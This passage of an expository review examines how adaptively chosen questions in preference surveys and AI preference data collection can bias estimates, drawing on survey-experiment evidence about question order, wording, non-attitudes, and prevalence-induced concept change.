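The winner's curse probably explains only part of the 42%, since it raised estimates by only about 12% to 18% in the simulations. The two groups contained different people, so chance could account for some of the rest. Hauser and Toubia also mention an earlier proposal by Green, Krieger and Agarwal (1991) that respondents stretch their ratings to use the whole scale. Someone who sees only nearly equal products might therefore exaggerate small differences. That would shift the answers systematically and add to the estimation bias, and the two effects can't be separated using the survey data.

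Hauser and Toubia call the effects modest. They put response error at about 21% of total utility, roughly the size of the bias, and conclude that only decisions very sensitive to the exact values would change. But even a modest bias can matter when it is uneven. In one simulation, a waterproof boot for the bag was truly worth $150 to shoppers. Because the program overestimated the value of the boot by 12% but the value of a $30 price cut by 18%, the boot seemed worth only $142. A manufacturer who could make it for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

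### Ratings and choices

Utility balance is harder to defend for ratings than for choices. Close comparisons make choices more informative, but a rating shows the size of the difference whether it is large or small. Balanced pairs also tend to repeat one another's information. In the simulations, Hauser and Toubia found balanced questions 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set.

They found no comparable bias in the polyhedral method, an adaptive method that asks for choices. It tracks all the feature values that fit the answers so far and aims its next question at the direction in which those values are most uncertain. In the technical appendix, 200 simulated respondents each answered 16 questions, choosing among four products each time, and the errors did not differ significantly from those with fixed questions.

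This result is reassuring about choices like those in the kidney survey, but it comes from testing one method in one setting. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) reviewed other work on adaptive choice surveys and found no agreement on whether they bias estimates. Bradley and Daly (1993) concluded that such surveys can produce biased estimates when tastes vary between people, but Richardson (2002) simulated a survey on the value of travel time and found no bias.

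### When the analysis can ignore the selection

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that analysts can ignore how the program picked its questions if they use the likelihood properly. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data under a given set of preferences. For questions q, answers a and preferences w, it is a product:

P(a₁ | q₁, w) × P(q₂ | q₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | q₂, w) × …

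The second factor is the probability that the program picks question 2 given answer 1. The program has no access to w, so this factor is the same for every w. If the program follows a fixed rule, the factor is 1. The analyst can drop it because it does not make any set of preferences more likely than another.

A conference essay published by Sawtooth Software (2008), which sells the adaptive rating program, acknowledges the bias. It simulates people who value two features at 1 and 2 and answer three questions, the last of which depends on the first two answers. Estimating each person separately and averaging the results gives about 1.20 and 2.41. The essay argues that this bias is an average over imaginary repetitions of a survey, and that an analyst, who has only one set of answers, should condition on it.

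The laptop bag example shows how much the bias depends on the analysis. Fitting one pair of values to the answers of many identical shoppers, instead of estimating each shopper separately, removes the bias. Half the shoppers gave a first answer of 3 and half gave −1, so the average difference is 1. The second answers average 3 for the handle and 2 for the pocket. The true values fit all three averages exactly.

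Pooling works here because the shoppers all have the same tastes. If tastes differ, the people who get a second question about the pocket are mostly those who care little for pockets. Hauser and Toubia simulated this too and found that pooled estimates were 41% too low. They still found a downward bias with the kind of model that lets each person have their own values and estimates how those values vary across the population.

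Danaf and colleagues attribute these results to missing data. Before the paired questions, respondents had rated how important each feature was. The program used these ratings to choose its questions, but Hauser and Toubia left the ratings out of the estimation. Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues used every answer in their three-question simulation and still found a bias when they averaged separate estimates.

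According to Danaf and colleagues, the estimates approach the truth as the sample grows if the first questions do not depend on the respondent's tastes, the analysis includes every answer that influenced a later question, and the likelihood correctly describes how the data arose.

A survey team can meet the first two conditions by keeping good records. The third requires a correct response model, which nobody can guarantee. Dropping the selection factor leaves the answer factors, such as P(a₂ | q₂, w), which are correct only if each answer depends on just the current question and fixed preferences. If earlier patients change how a respondent sees later ones, the second answer also depends on the first question and the formula is wrong. It is also wrong if respondents change their weights midway. The likelihood argument therefore addresses estimation bias when the answers are faithful, but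 not systematic shifts.

### Simulations since 2025

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study what happens when the model is wrong. They divide a learner's prediction error into three parts. The first is the error of the best model of the assumed type, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second is the distance between that best model and the one the learner fitted. The third depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction and reinforce each other, or point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

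In one experiment, the true relationship was a curve and the learner fitted a straight line. A rule that favoured informative questions but penalized unrepresentative ones beat both random selection and purely informative selection. Another rule, which also favoured questions likely to make the errors cancel, did best. It did best again in two further experiments, on locating a sound source and on drug levels in blood, even though its questions were the least representative. Representative questions are therefore a sensible protection against a wrong model, but not always the best choice. Using the corrected rules also requires knowing what cases the model will eventually face. None of the experiments involved human preferences.

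Another approach is to make the learner rely less on its model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the standard Bayesian update with a more cautious one, both when choosing questions and when learning from the answers.

Work on language models often uses other models as respondents. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to seven billion parameters on the judgments of reward models and GPT-5 models. Its active selection rule chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in quality. Compared with choosing pairs at random, the rule did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

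Active selection did protect one of the weaker models, Gemma-2B, in the harmlessness tests. Random selection sometimes made it lose much of its general ability, with average drops of about 10 and 12 points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges, while active selection kept the change close to zero. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and none of the largest models. Still, their results weaken the case for accepting some distortion in return for efficiency, since the efficiency gain may be small.

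### What simulated respondents leave out

New methods still rely on the standard response model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a faster way to choose questions when the learner is a neural network. The method assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, whether they come from a person or from a program that knows the true rewards. A simulation in which answers follow that formula can show that the method is efficient, but not that people answer this way.

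Even the simulated respondents that Keswani and colleagues designed to be difficult changed their weights at a preset moment, regardless of which patients they had seen. In a real survey, the questions themselves may change a person's weights, through fatigue or comparison with earlier cases. Active and random selection would then leave the same person with different preferences, and there would be no single set of true weights for scoring both methods.

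Simulated respondents also don't react to a question's wording or to whether a case seems realistic. A researcher can program any of these reactions, but the result then depends on how strong the researcher makes them. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random comparisons. Experiments that vary the order, wording or mix of questions can already show how strongly people react to each.

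## Survey experiments on order, wording and unfamiliar subjects

Survey researchers have measured how the order and wording of questions affect answers since the 1930s, mostly with the split-ballot design. They randomly divide respondents into two halves and give each half a different version of the questionnaire. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the halves too large to be chance must come from the version. If opinion is evenly divided and each half has 500 people, chance produces a difference of more than about 6 percentage points only one time in twenty.

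The design detects systematic shifts, because noise averages out within each half. It doesn't show which half gave the more faithful answers. It also compares groups rather than individuals, so it can miss a change that pushes some people towards "yes" and others towards "no".

### Four steps from a question to an answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) sets out the standard account of how people answer survey questions. A respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, combine it into a judgment and fit that judgment to the available answers. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) recommends this account to people who collect training data for AI. It adds that respondents can go back a step, for example when the answer options change how they read the question, and that many people take shortcuts to save effort.

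A machine-chosen question can cause problems at each step. For example, it might describe a kidney patient who would gain no years of life from a transplant but would work 50 hours a week. A respondent may assume this is a misprint, or imagine that the transplant would make the patient's remaining time more comfortable. The learner will still treat the answer as a response to the case as written.

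According to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, many people retrieve only a sample of their beliefs about an issue, and earlier questions affect which beliefs come to mind. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88% among those who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance. An active learner with an uncertain estimate of how much dependents matter will keep selecting questions about dependents, which will keep them on the respondent's mind.

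At the judgment step, a respondent who finds a close comparison tiring may decide it on a single feature. At the reporting step, a respondent with no preference must still pick A or B if those are the only options, and may pick whichever looks consistent with earlier answers.

Adaptive questioning can also give people a reason to misreport. Eckman and colleagues describe surveys in which a "yes" leads to follow-up questions, and some respondents learn to answer "no" to finish sooner. A similar incentive arises when a learning algorithm stops asking once it is confident, because people can finish sooner by answering according to a simple rule. This incentive is absent when the number of queries is fixed.

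### Questions that remind people of a principle

In the best-known order experiment, from 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to send news home. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When people had first answered whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, as Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) recount in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. Many people who had claimed this right for American reporters felt bound to grant it to Communist reporters too.

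Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment around 1980 and found a smaller but still large effect. The counts in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* (1992) show that support for admitting Communist reporters was 57% when that question came first and 76% when it came second. Support for sending American reporters fell from 83% to 66% when that question came second. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues found the effect again in *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), which tested 13 psychological findings on 6,344 people in 36 samples. They replaced the Communist country with a modern equivalent, which for Americans was North Korea.

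Stark and colleagues retested a similar pair of questions, on whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on elections. In the original 1947 poll, asking a question second lowered support for union spending from 23% to 16% and raised support for business spending from 13% to 24%. In the United States in 2014, the shifts were only 5 to 6 points. Across 11 samples from ten countries, the expected effect appeared in six of the seven where people favoured one side, and in none of the four where people viewed both sides alike, presumably because there was no favouritism to correct.

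It is hard to tell which of these answers is faithful, because the earlier question may have pressured people to appear consistent or reminded them of a principle they hold. The same could happen in a kidney survey if a respondent favours a patient who cares for elderly parents and then feels obliged to give similar weight to young children. A learner that asked about children first would get a different answer, and the designer could not tell from a split ballot alone which answer to use.

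### Assimilation and contrast

Asking one question just before another can reduce the difference between their answers or increase it. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* calls the first effect assimilation and the second contrast.

In the textbook example, Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question came first. The researchers attributed the increase to assimilation, meaning that people who had just thought about their relationship included it in their judgment of life. In another version, a shared introduction presented the two questions as a pair, and the correlation fell to 0.18. People apparently took "life as a whole" to mean the rest of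 their life, since they had already reported on the relationship.

The main finding failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) put the two questions to 7,460 people and found a correlation of 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. Most participants had done other tasks first, which might have weakened the effect, but the correlation was 0.41 in both orders among the 470 who began with these questions. Surveys of married people had already given inconsistent results. In the American data that Smith analysed, asking about marriage first raised the share of very happily married people who called their whole life very happy from 48% to 56%, but he notes that a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser found the opposite.

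A question about abortion gives stronger evidence of a shift, although the cause is unclear. In 1979, 61% of Americans said a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Support was 13 points lower among people who had just been asked whether abortion should be legal if the baby is likely to have a serious defect. The order barely affected answers about the defect. Stark and colleagues tested the pair in 14 samples from 12 countries and found no effect in Japan. In the other 13 samples, support was 3 to 21 points lower when the defect question came first, though one of the American results was not statistically significant.

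Contrast is one explanation, because wanting no more children may seem a weak reason for abortion after people have considered a serious defect. Another is subtraction, in which people exclude the defect from the woman's possible reasons because the researcher has already asked about it. Both explanations require people to find the defect a better reason than wanting no more children, yet the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where support was about the same for both reasons. When earlier researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, no respondent mentioned birth defects, which is evidence against subtraction in particular.

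For active elicitation, the size of the shift matters more than its cause. A learner may present a patient with a very strong claim and then one with a moderate claim, and the second may look weaker than if it had come first. Stark and colleagues also found that, across countries, support for each practice when its question came first correlated at 0.91 or more with support when it came second. A researcher would rank the countries in much the same way with either order, even though the two orders gave different levels of support. Similarly, a hospital that only needs to rank patients may still get a sound ranking if every patient's score shifts by about the same amount, but not if the shift depends on which patient came before.

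### When the effect depends on the earlier answer

Smith argues that an order effect often depends on how the person answered the earlier question, whereas most studies attribute it to the question itself. In 8 of the 10 cases he examined, all or much of the effect came from people who had given particular answers.

One of his examples concerns support for the contras, the rebels then fighting the Nicaraguan government. Just before asking about aid to the contras, interviewers asked some people about Cuba and others about Vietnam. Among those who largely agreed with the statements about Cuba, 58% supported aid after the Cuba questions and 39% after the Vietnam questions. Among those who agreed less, the figures were 26% and 17%, a gap about half as large.

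Question order can even shift different people's answers in opposite directions. Questions about alienation, such as whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, generally lowered confidence in big companies when they came first. Among people who agreed with three of the six statements, 10% had a great deal of confidence when these questions came first, compared with 33% when they came second. Among people who agreed with none, the share was higher when the questions came first, at 52% compared with 40%, although these groups contained only 68 and 40 people. An average over the whole sample would understate how many people the order affected.

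In active elicitation, an order effect that occurs mainly in one group can affect everyone who sees a question. Suppose a program asks whether a patient's age should count, then asks only those who say yes about young parents. If the first question affects answers to the second mainly among those people, everyone who reaches the second question is in the affected group. Later analysis can't use randomized order to remove the effect, because everyone in that group answered the questions in the same order.

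### A regularity across national surveys

Wang and colleagues looked for a general pattern in order effects. One such effect appeared in a 1997 Gallup poll that asked about a thousand Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, varying which man came first. Among respondents asked about each man first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest, a gap of 18 points. Among those asked about each man second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so each man's rating moved towards the other's.

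Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, borrow the mathematics of quantum physics, in which the result of one measurement can depend on an earlier one. They do not need the brain to be a quantum computer. In their model, answering a question changes the person's state of mind, and the next answer comes from the new state. For two yes-or-no questions asked back to back, it predicts that

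P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

Question order may change how many people say yes without changing how many give different answers to the two questions. Among people who answered both questions in the Gallup poll, asking about Gore first raised the share who called both men honest from 49% to 56% and lowered the share who called neither honest from 29% to 21%. The share who called only one of them honest was 22% in both orders.

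The researchers tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and on two experiments of their own. Inside Science reports that it held whenever the two questions were asked back to back and failed, as predicted, in a survey where something else came between them. The evidence is weaker than the number of surveys suggests, because the equality also holds whenever order makes no difference, so only surveys with a real order effect seriously test it.

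Theorists disagree about what the success means. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that conventional quantum theory cannot jointly explain order effects and people's tendency to repeat an answer when asked the same question again. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a recent paper, treats the equality as confirmed across attitude, perception and memory tasks, and concludes that order effects are part of how judgment works rather than biases to correct. That conclusion resembles Slovic's view that people construct preferences while answering. A designer must still decide which question order should determine a hospital's policy.

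Whatever its explanation, the regularity means that an order effect may not change how consistent the answers are. In the Gallup poll, just as many people gave matching answers in one order as in the other, so a learner that checked for contradictions would have found nothing wrong with either set.

### How often order matters

Famous examples exaggerate how often a question's context changes the answers, because researchers designed many of them to produce an effect. Smith counted unplanned effects in two large surveys whose versions happened to place questions in different contexts. Of 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey, 14 showed a significant difference, and he judged that 6 of these were probably real. Schuman and Presser had earlier checked 113 questions in a Detroit survey and found 3 probable effects. The combined rate of probable effects is about one question in fifty.

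Null results also appear in studies designed to find an effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and question order made no detectable difference to the answers. With roughly 440 people per version, the study could have missed a shift of a few points.

Smith warns that his figure is probably too low, because both surveys kept questions on the same topic together in a fixed order and closely related questions affect one another most. An active learner selects dozens of closely related questions in a row, so one in fifty is probably too low for the answers it collects. Unrelated questions in between usually weaken an effect. Sometimes the effect seems to end after a single question, as when the alienation questions lowered confidence in the first of 13 institutions on a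 list but not in the other 12. But in a session entirely about kidney patients, every question after the first immediately follows a related one.

### Order in moral dilemmas

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order of cases changes the judgments of moral philosophers, who would seem the people least likely to be affected. They used scenarios such as the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save five. In one version the agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person, and in the other the agent pushes someone into its path. *Many Labs 2* found that 71% of participants judged a version of the diversion permissible, while 17% judged the push permissible.

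In such experiments, people who see the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly, while seeing the diversion first has less effect on judgments of the push. One explanation is that people who have just condemned killing one to save five feel they must condemn it again. On this account, people who first approved the diversion still find pushing someone repugnant, so they make an exception.

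In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral cases influenced the judgments of professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics to a similar degree. The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed related general principles, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. A system that used particular cases to discover someone's principles could therefore change those principles.

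In their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), some participants were told to pause and consider other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or expertise on the issue. Asking respondents to think harder or recruiting experts is therefore not a dependable remedy, at least for dilemmas of this kind.

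### Wording that leaves the facts unchanged

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, published in 1981, is the standard demonstration of a framing effect. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, program A will save 200 people, while program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people will die under A, while B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Both versions describe the same outcomes, but 72% of respondents chose the certain option, A, when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% chose it when they were described as deaths. Klein and colleagues replicated the effect.

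Mandel (2014) objected that readers might not take the descriptions to mean the same thing, since "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200" and "400 people will die" can mean "at least 400". When he added the word "exactly", the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found the effect after removing the ambiguity. If Mandel is right, people were answering two different questions sensibly, but a learner that treated the descriptions as identical would still infer their preferences incorrectly.

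A change of verb can have a similar effect. Rugg asked Americans in 1941 whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. When the question was whether to forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes. Opponents apparently found it easier to withhold permission than to impose a ban. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect than Rugg's, though it varied more in size between samples than most effects they tested. Asking which patient should be refused a kidney may therefore elicit a different preference than asking who should receive it.

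People can give the same difference more weight in one setting than in another, even when the wording is identical. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 68% of people said they would travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 item, but only 29% would for a $125 item. *Many Labs 2* updated the products and prices and found that 49% and 32% of its 7,228 participants would make the trip, an effect less than half as large. A linear response model cannot represent this pattern, because it gives five dollars, or five working hours, the same value in every setting.

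Other effects did not replicate. An early study reported that people expected a phone called the P97 to make 58% of its sales in the United States, compared with 52% for a P17, which suggested that the number in the name had influenced their estimates. In *Many Labs 2*, 6,826 people estimated sales in their own region, and the averages were 50% for the P97 and 49% for the P17. Klein and colleagues found that neither a faint picture of banknotes behind the page nor an American flag in photographs shown earlier affected political attitudes. Numbers that the researchers presented as relevant to an estimate did have large effects.

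Most of the effects that replicated changed what people took the question to be about, while those that failed to replicate relied on incidental details. The life-satisfaction experiment is an exception, and the replication projects did not choose their studies to test this difference. Still, the pattern suggests that the designer of a kidney survey should worry more about the choice between "gain" and "lose" than about whether a patient is labeled 17 or 97.

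### Opinions on laws that do not exist

A synthesized query may describe a situation the respondent has never considered. The closest survey parallel is a question about something nobody could have an opinion on. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati whether the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed, and about a third gave an opinion. When the *Washington Post* asked about the same imaginary law in 1995, about four in ten people gave a view. Just over half did when the question added that either President Clinton or the Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it.

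Schuman and Presser found much the same with real but obscure bills. About 30% of people gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 when interviewers asked for one, but only about 10% did when the question invited them to say they had no opinion.

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many answers to ordinary political questions do not reflect real opinions. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that a minority had a firm view and the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

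Achen (1975) replied that vague questions could make people with stable opinions look inconsistent, and that opinions appeared far more stable after correcting for measurement error. Zaller and Feldman (1992) took a middle position, arguing that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. This view explains unstable answers without assuming that people have nothing to report. It also fits the order effects, because an earlier question can change which considerations come to mind.

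If some answers are non-attitudes, uncertainty sampling will keep selecting questions on subjects where people answer at random. Selecting questions by mutual information avoids this only if the response model allows for a person having no view on that kind of case. The standard model, with one β for every query, does not allow for this, so the learner will treat random answers as evidence that the person is indifferent between the options.

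### What a "don't know" option changes

Researchers disagree about whether surveys should offer a "don't know" option. Some argue that it lets people avoid thinking, and others that forcing an answer produces opinions where none exist. Schuman and Presser found that explicitly inviting people to report no opinion typically raised the share who did so by about 20 percentage points.

People who label data seem to choose "don't know" much less often than survey respondents do. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and others (2022) in which half the labellers could answer "don't know". Fewer than 3% did, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Labellers may need the option less because they have the text in front of them, while survey respondents may never have heard of the bill they are asked about. Paid labellers may also worry about seeming incompetent. In a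 study by Bassignana and Plank (2022), labellers flagged uncertainty more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also did worse on those kinds. The flags were therefore useful information, which is consistent with the theoretical advantage of "I don't know" over a wrong answer.

In a survey about who should receive a kidney, the case is on the screen, as it is in labelling, so respondents can always find something to say. But as in surveys on unfamiliar subjects, they may have no settled view on how to weigh ten dependents against fifteen years of waiting. A "don't know" option would help to identify such questions, even if respondents rarely used it.

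### Reading a purpose into an odd question

People who give opinions on imaginary laws may be inferring what the question means rather than answering at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is being relevant and informative, and use that assumption to fill in what the speaker leaves out. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (1987) applies this logic to sequences of general and specific questions. The subtraction explanation of the abortion result relies on the same idea, since someone who has just heard about birth defects may assume the next question is about something else.

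Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991) tested the idea with a fictitious subject. They asked German students about an "educational contribution" without saying what it was. Some had just estimated the average tuition fees of American students, and others the financial support that the Swedish government gives its students. Those asked about Sweden favored the contribution more. Apparently they took it to be money that students would receive, while the other group took it to be a fee, so both groups gave reasonable answers to questions the researchers had not asked.

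People also draw information from the answer options. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched each day. About 16% reported more than two and a half hours when that was the top category, compared with about 38% when most of the categories were above two and a half hours. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described a typical person and placed themselves in relation to it. Klein and colleagues replicated the effect.

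A person answering a machine's questions may make the same assumption of relevance, even though no one chose the questions to convey anything. A respondent who sees a patient with ten elderly dependents might conclude that the survey is about dependents, or that the researchers consider ten a normal number. The respondent might then give dependents more weight, so the question would increase the weight it was meant to measure. People wrote the questions in these experiments, so direct tests are needed to show how strong such inferences are when an algorithm selects the questions.

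### The same effects in data labelling

Data labelling resembles active elicitation more than an opinion poll does. A labeller makes the same kind of judgment about a long run of similar items, which an algorithm may choose. Eckman and colleagues argue that labels depend on the four steps of answering as much as survey responses do, and that AI researchers have made little use of what survey researchers know about those steps.

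An experiment by Kern and others (2023) supports the comparison between labelling data and answering surveys. Labellers judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, with both questions either on one screen or on separate screens. Those who saw separate screens identified more tweets as hate speech and more as offensive, and models trained on their labels performed better. Similarly, people taking surveys consider each option more carefully when they answer a series of yes-or-no questions than when they tick items on a list.

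Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that labellers were less likely to mark tweets as hate speech or offensive language when the tweets appeared later in the sequence. The study's design could not show why. Labellers may have grown tired or harder to shock, or earlier tweets may have made later ones look mild. Beck's 2022 study had produced preliminary evidence of this last effect, and Mathur and others (2017) had detected order effects in two standard language datasets.

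The usual protection is to show each labeller the items in a different random order. This does not remove order effects, as Eckman and colleagues point out, but it stops a single sequence from affecting everyone in the same way. It works best when many people's labels are pooled. A learner estimating one respondent's weights has only that respondent's sequence, so it cannot average over different orders.

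Random order is also incompatible with active learning. Eckman and colleagues suggest that if order effects are large, the algorithm should account for contrast and assimilation when picking items. They knew of no research that had considered the model's needs and the labeller's reactions together. Survey researchers have adaptive questionnaires that resemble active learning, but few use them, partly because they worry about order effects.

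## Laboratory experiments on the mix and range of cases

An active learner changes both the mix and the order of cases a person sees, because it drops clear-cut cases as the session goes on. Psychologists have studied how changing the mix affects judgment. In all their experiments, they set the mix in advance instead of using a learning algorithm, so they could test the effect of the mix alone.

### When one kind of case becomes rare

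Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of them came from the blue half of the range. That share stayed the same for one group, but for the other it began to fall after 200 dots and reached 6% by the 351st.

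The researchers then compared answers to the first 200 dots and the last 200. When the mix stayed the same, people called each shade blue about as often at the end as at the start, but when blue dots became rare, they called more of the in-between shades blue. Levari and colleagues named this widening of a category as clear examples of it become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change."

The same thing happened when students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were a threat, and when they acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reactions. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, and by the end about 4% were. As these became rarer, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

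Judging the proposals is the most similar of the three tasks to answering a moral survey, because nobody can measure how ethical a proposal is the way they can measure a dot's colour. If a learner stopped asking about kidney patients with very weak claims, people might similarly start to see middling claims as weak.

Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the shift in the colour task, but it still occurred when they warned people that blue dots would become less common. It also occurred when they asked people to respond the same way if they saw a dot again, even when they added a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. Compared with giving neither the instruction nor the bonus, the estimated shift was about 27% larger with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller with both. Only 91 people took part, across four groups, so these differences may not be reliable. A sudden drop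 in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the in-between shades blue.

The samples were small. The first colour study analysed 21 people, and the other six analysed between 22 and 91, all of them Harvard students. Each person made hundreds of judgments, so the results are precise for those individuals but give little information about how much people differ. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colours. But according to *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger), some people, particularly older adults, do not show the shift.

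### When rarity makes people more cautious

Research on visual search had found the opposite. In a simulated baggage check by Wolfe and others (2007), people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. This increase in misses, called the low-prevalence effect, arises mainly because people become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon, whereas the students in the colour task became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue.

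In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. They analysed 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In both sets, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they were not.

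The proposed explanation is that people try to behave consistently, but what they monitor can depend on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "no" more often and may compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar contrast when people searched for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, people missed more of them if they had feedback and reported more targets that were not there if they had none.

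A preference survey can't give this kind of feedback because it has no answer key. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking for fake IDs, similarly notes that screeners would be unnecessary if anyone knew the right answer. The experiments without feedback are therefore the relevant ones for preference elicitation.

Experiments without feedback give less consistent results than those with it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals were asked to pick out abnormal blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more cautious with feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found only a weak, non-significant shift without feedback.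 Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from earlier work that concept change is the weaker of the two effects. It appears most reliably when people get no feedback, do not know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for what counts as one. All three conditions are likely to hold in a survey about who deserves a kidney.

The shift also depends on what people are judging. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) review studies by Devine and others in which the shift appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They suggest that social expectations may determine where it appears. However, the study of men did find a shift when muscular bodies became more common, so people's judgments may shift only on features that matter to them.

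Even the result for women is uncertain. The original study had 419 participants. Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of psychology studies, repeated the experiment with 201 participants in 2024 and did not find the effect. Clearer Thinking attributes this to the design, which rarely showed the bodies that people found ambiguous, and does not treat the failed replication as strong evidence against the effect.

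Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether a small neural network would show the shift by training it on a sequence of cases in which one category became rare. The network then recognized nearly every case in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one, the opposite of the shift people showed in the colour task. Models trained to minimize errors tend to do this because guessing the common category is usually right. A simulated respondent built on such a model could therefore mislead a designer about how people will react to a changing mix.

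### Range-frequency theory

Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, offers an explanation for concept change. It assumes that people judge a case by its position among the cases they have seen. Position has two parts: the case's rank, and its distance along the range from the lowest case to the highest. If x is the i-th lowest of n cases, the judgment is

S(x) = c × (i − 1)/(n − 1) + (1 − c) × (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

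The number c, between 0 and 1, is the weight on rank. The table shows how someone who weights both parts equally (c = 0.5) would judge a case of severity 5 in three different sets.

| Severities seen | Rank part | Range part | Judgment of severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 2, … 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Removing the worst cases raises the judgment of the same case from 0.50 to 0.83. Keeping one case with a severity of 10 halves that increase. It restores the top of the range but not the ranking, because five of the other six cases are still milder than 5.

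In the colour task, a few very blue dots kept appearing, so the range barely changed, and under the theory the shift comes from rank. At the start, about half of the dots were less blue than a shade in the middle of the range, and by the end about 94% of them were. If range and rank are weighted equally, the judged blueness of that shade would rise from 0.50 to 0.72.

The theory also implies that more extreme examples of the rare category should counteract the shift. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari (2022) tested this by widening the range of the rare category, which reduced or removed the shift. The safeguard of showing respondents clear examples is based on this result.

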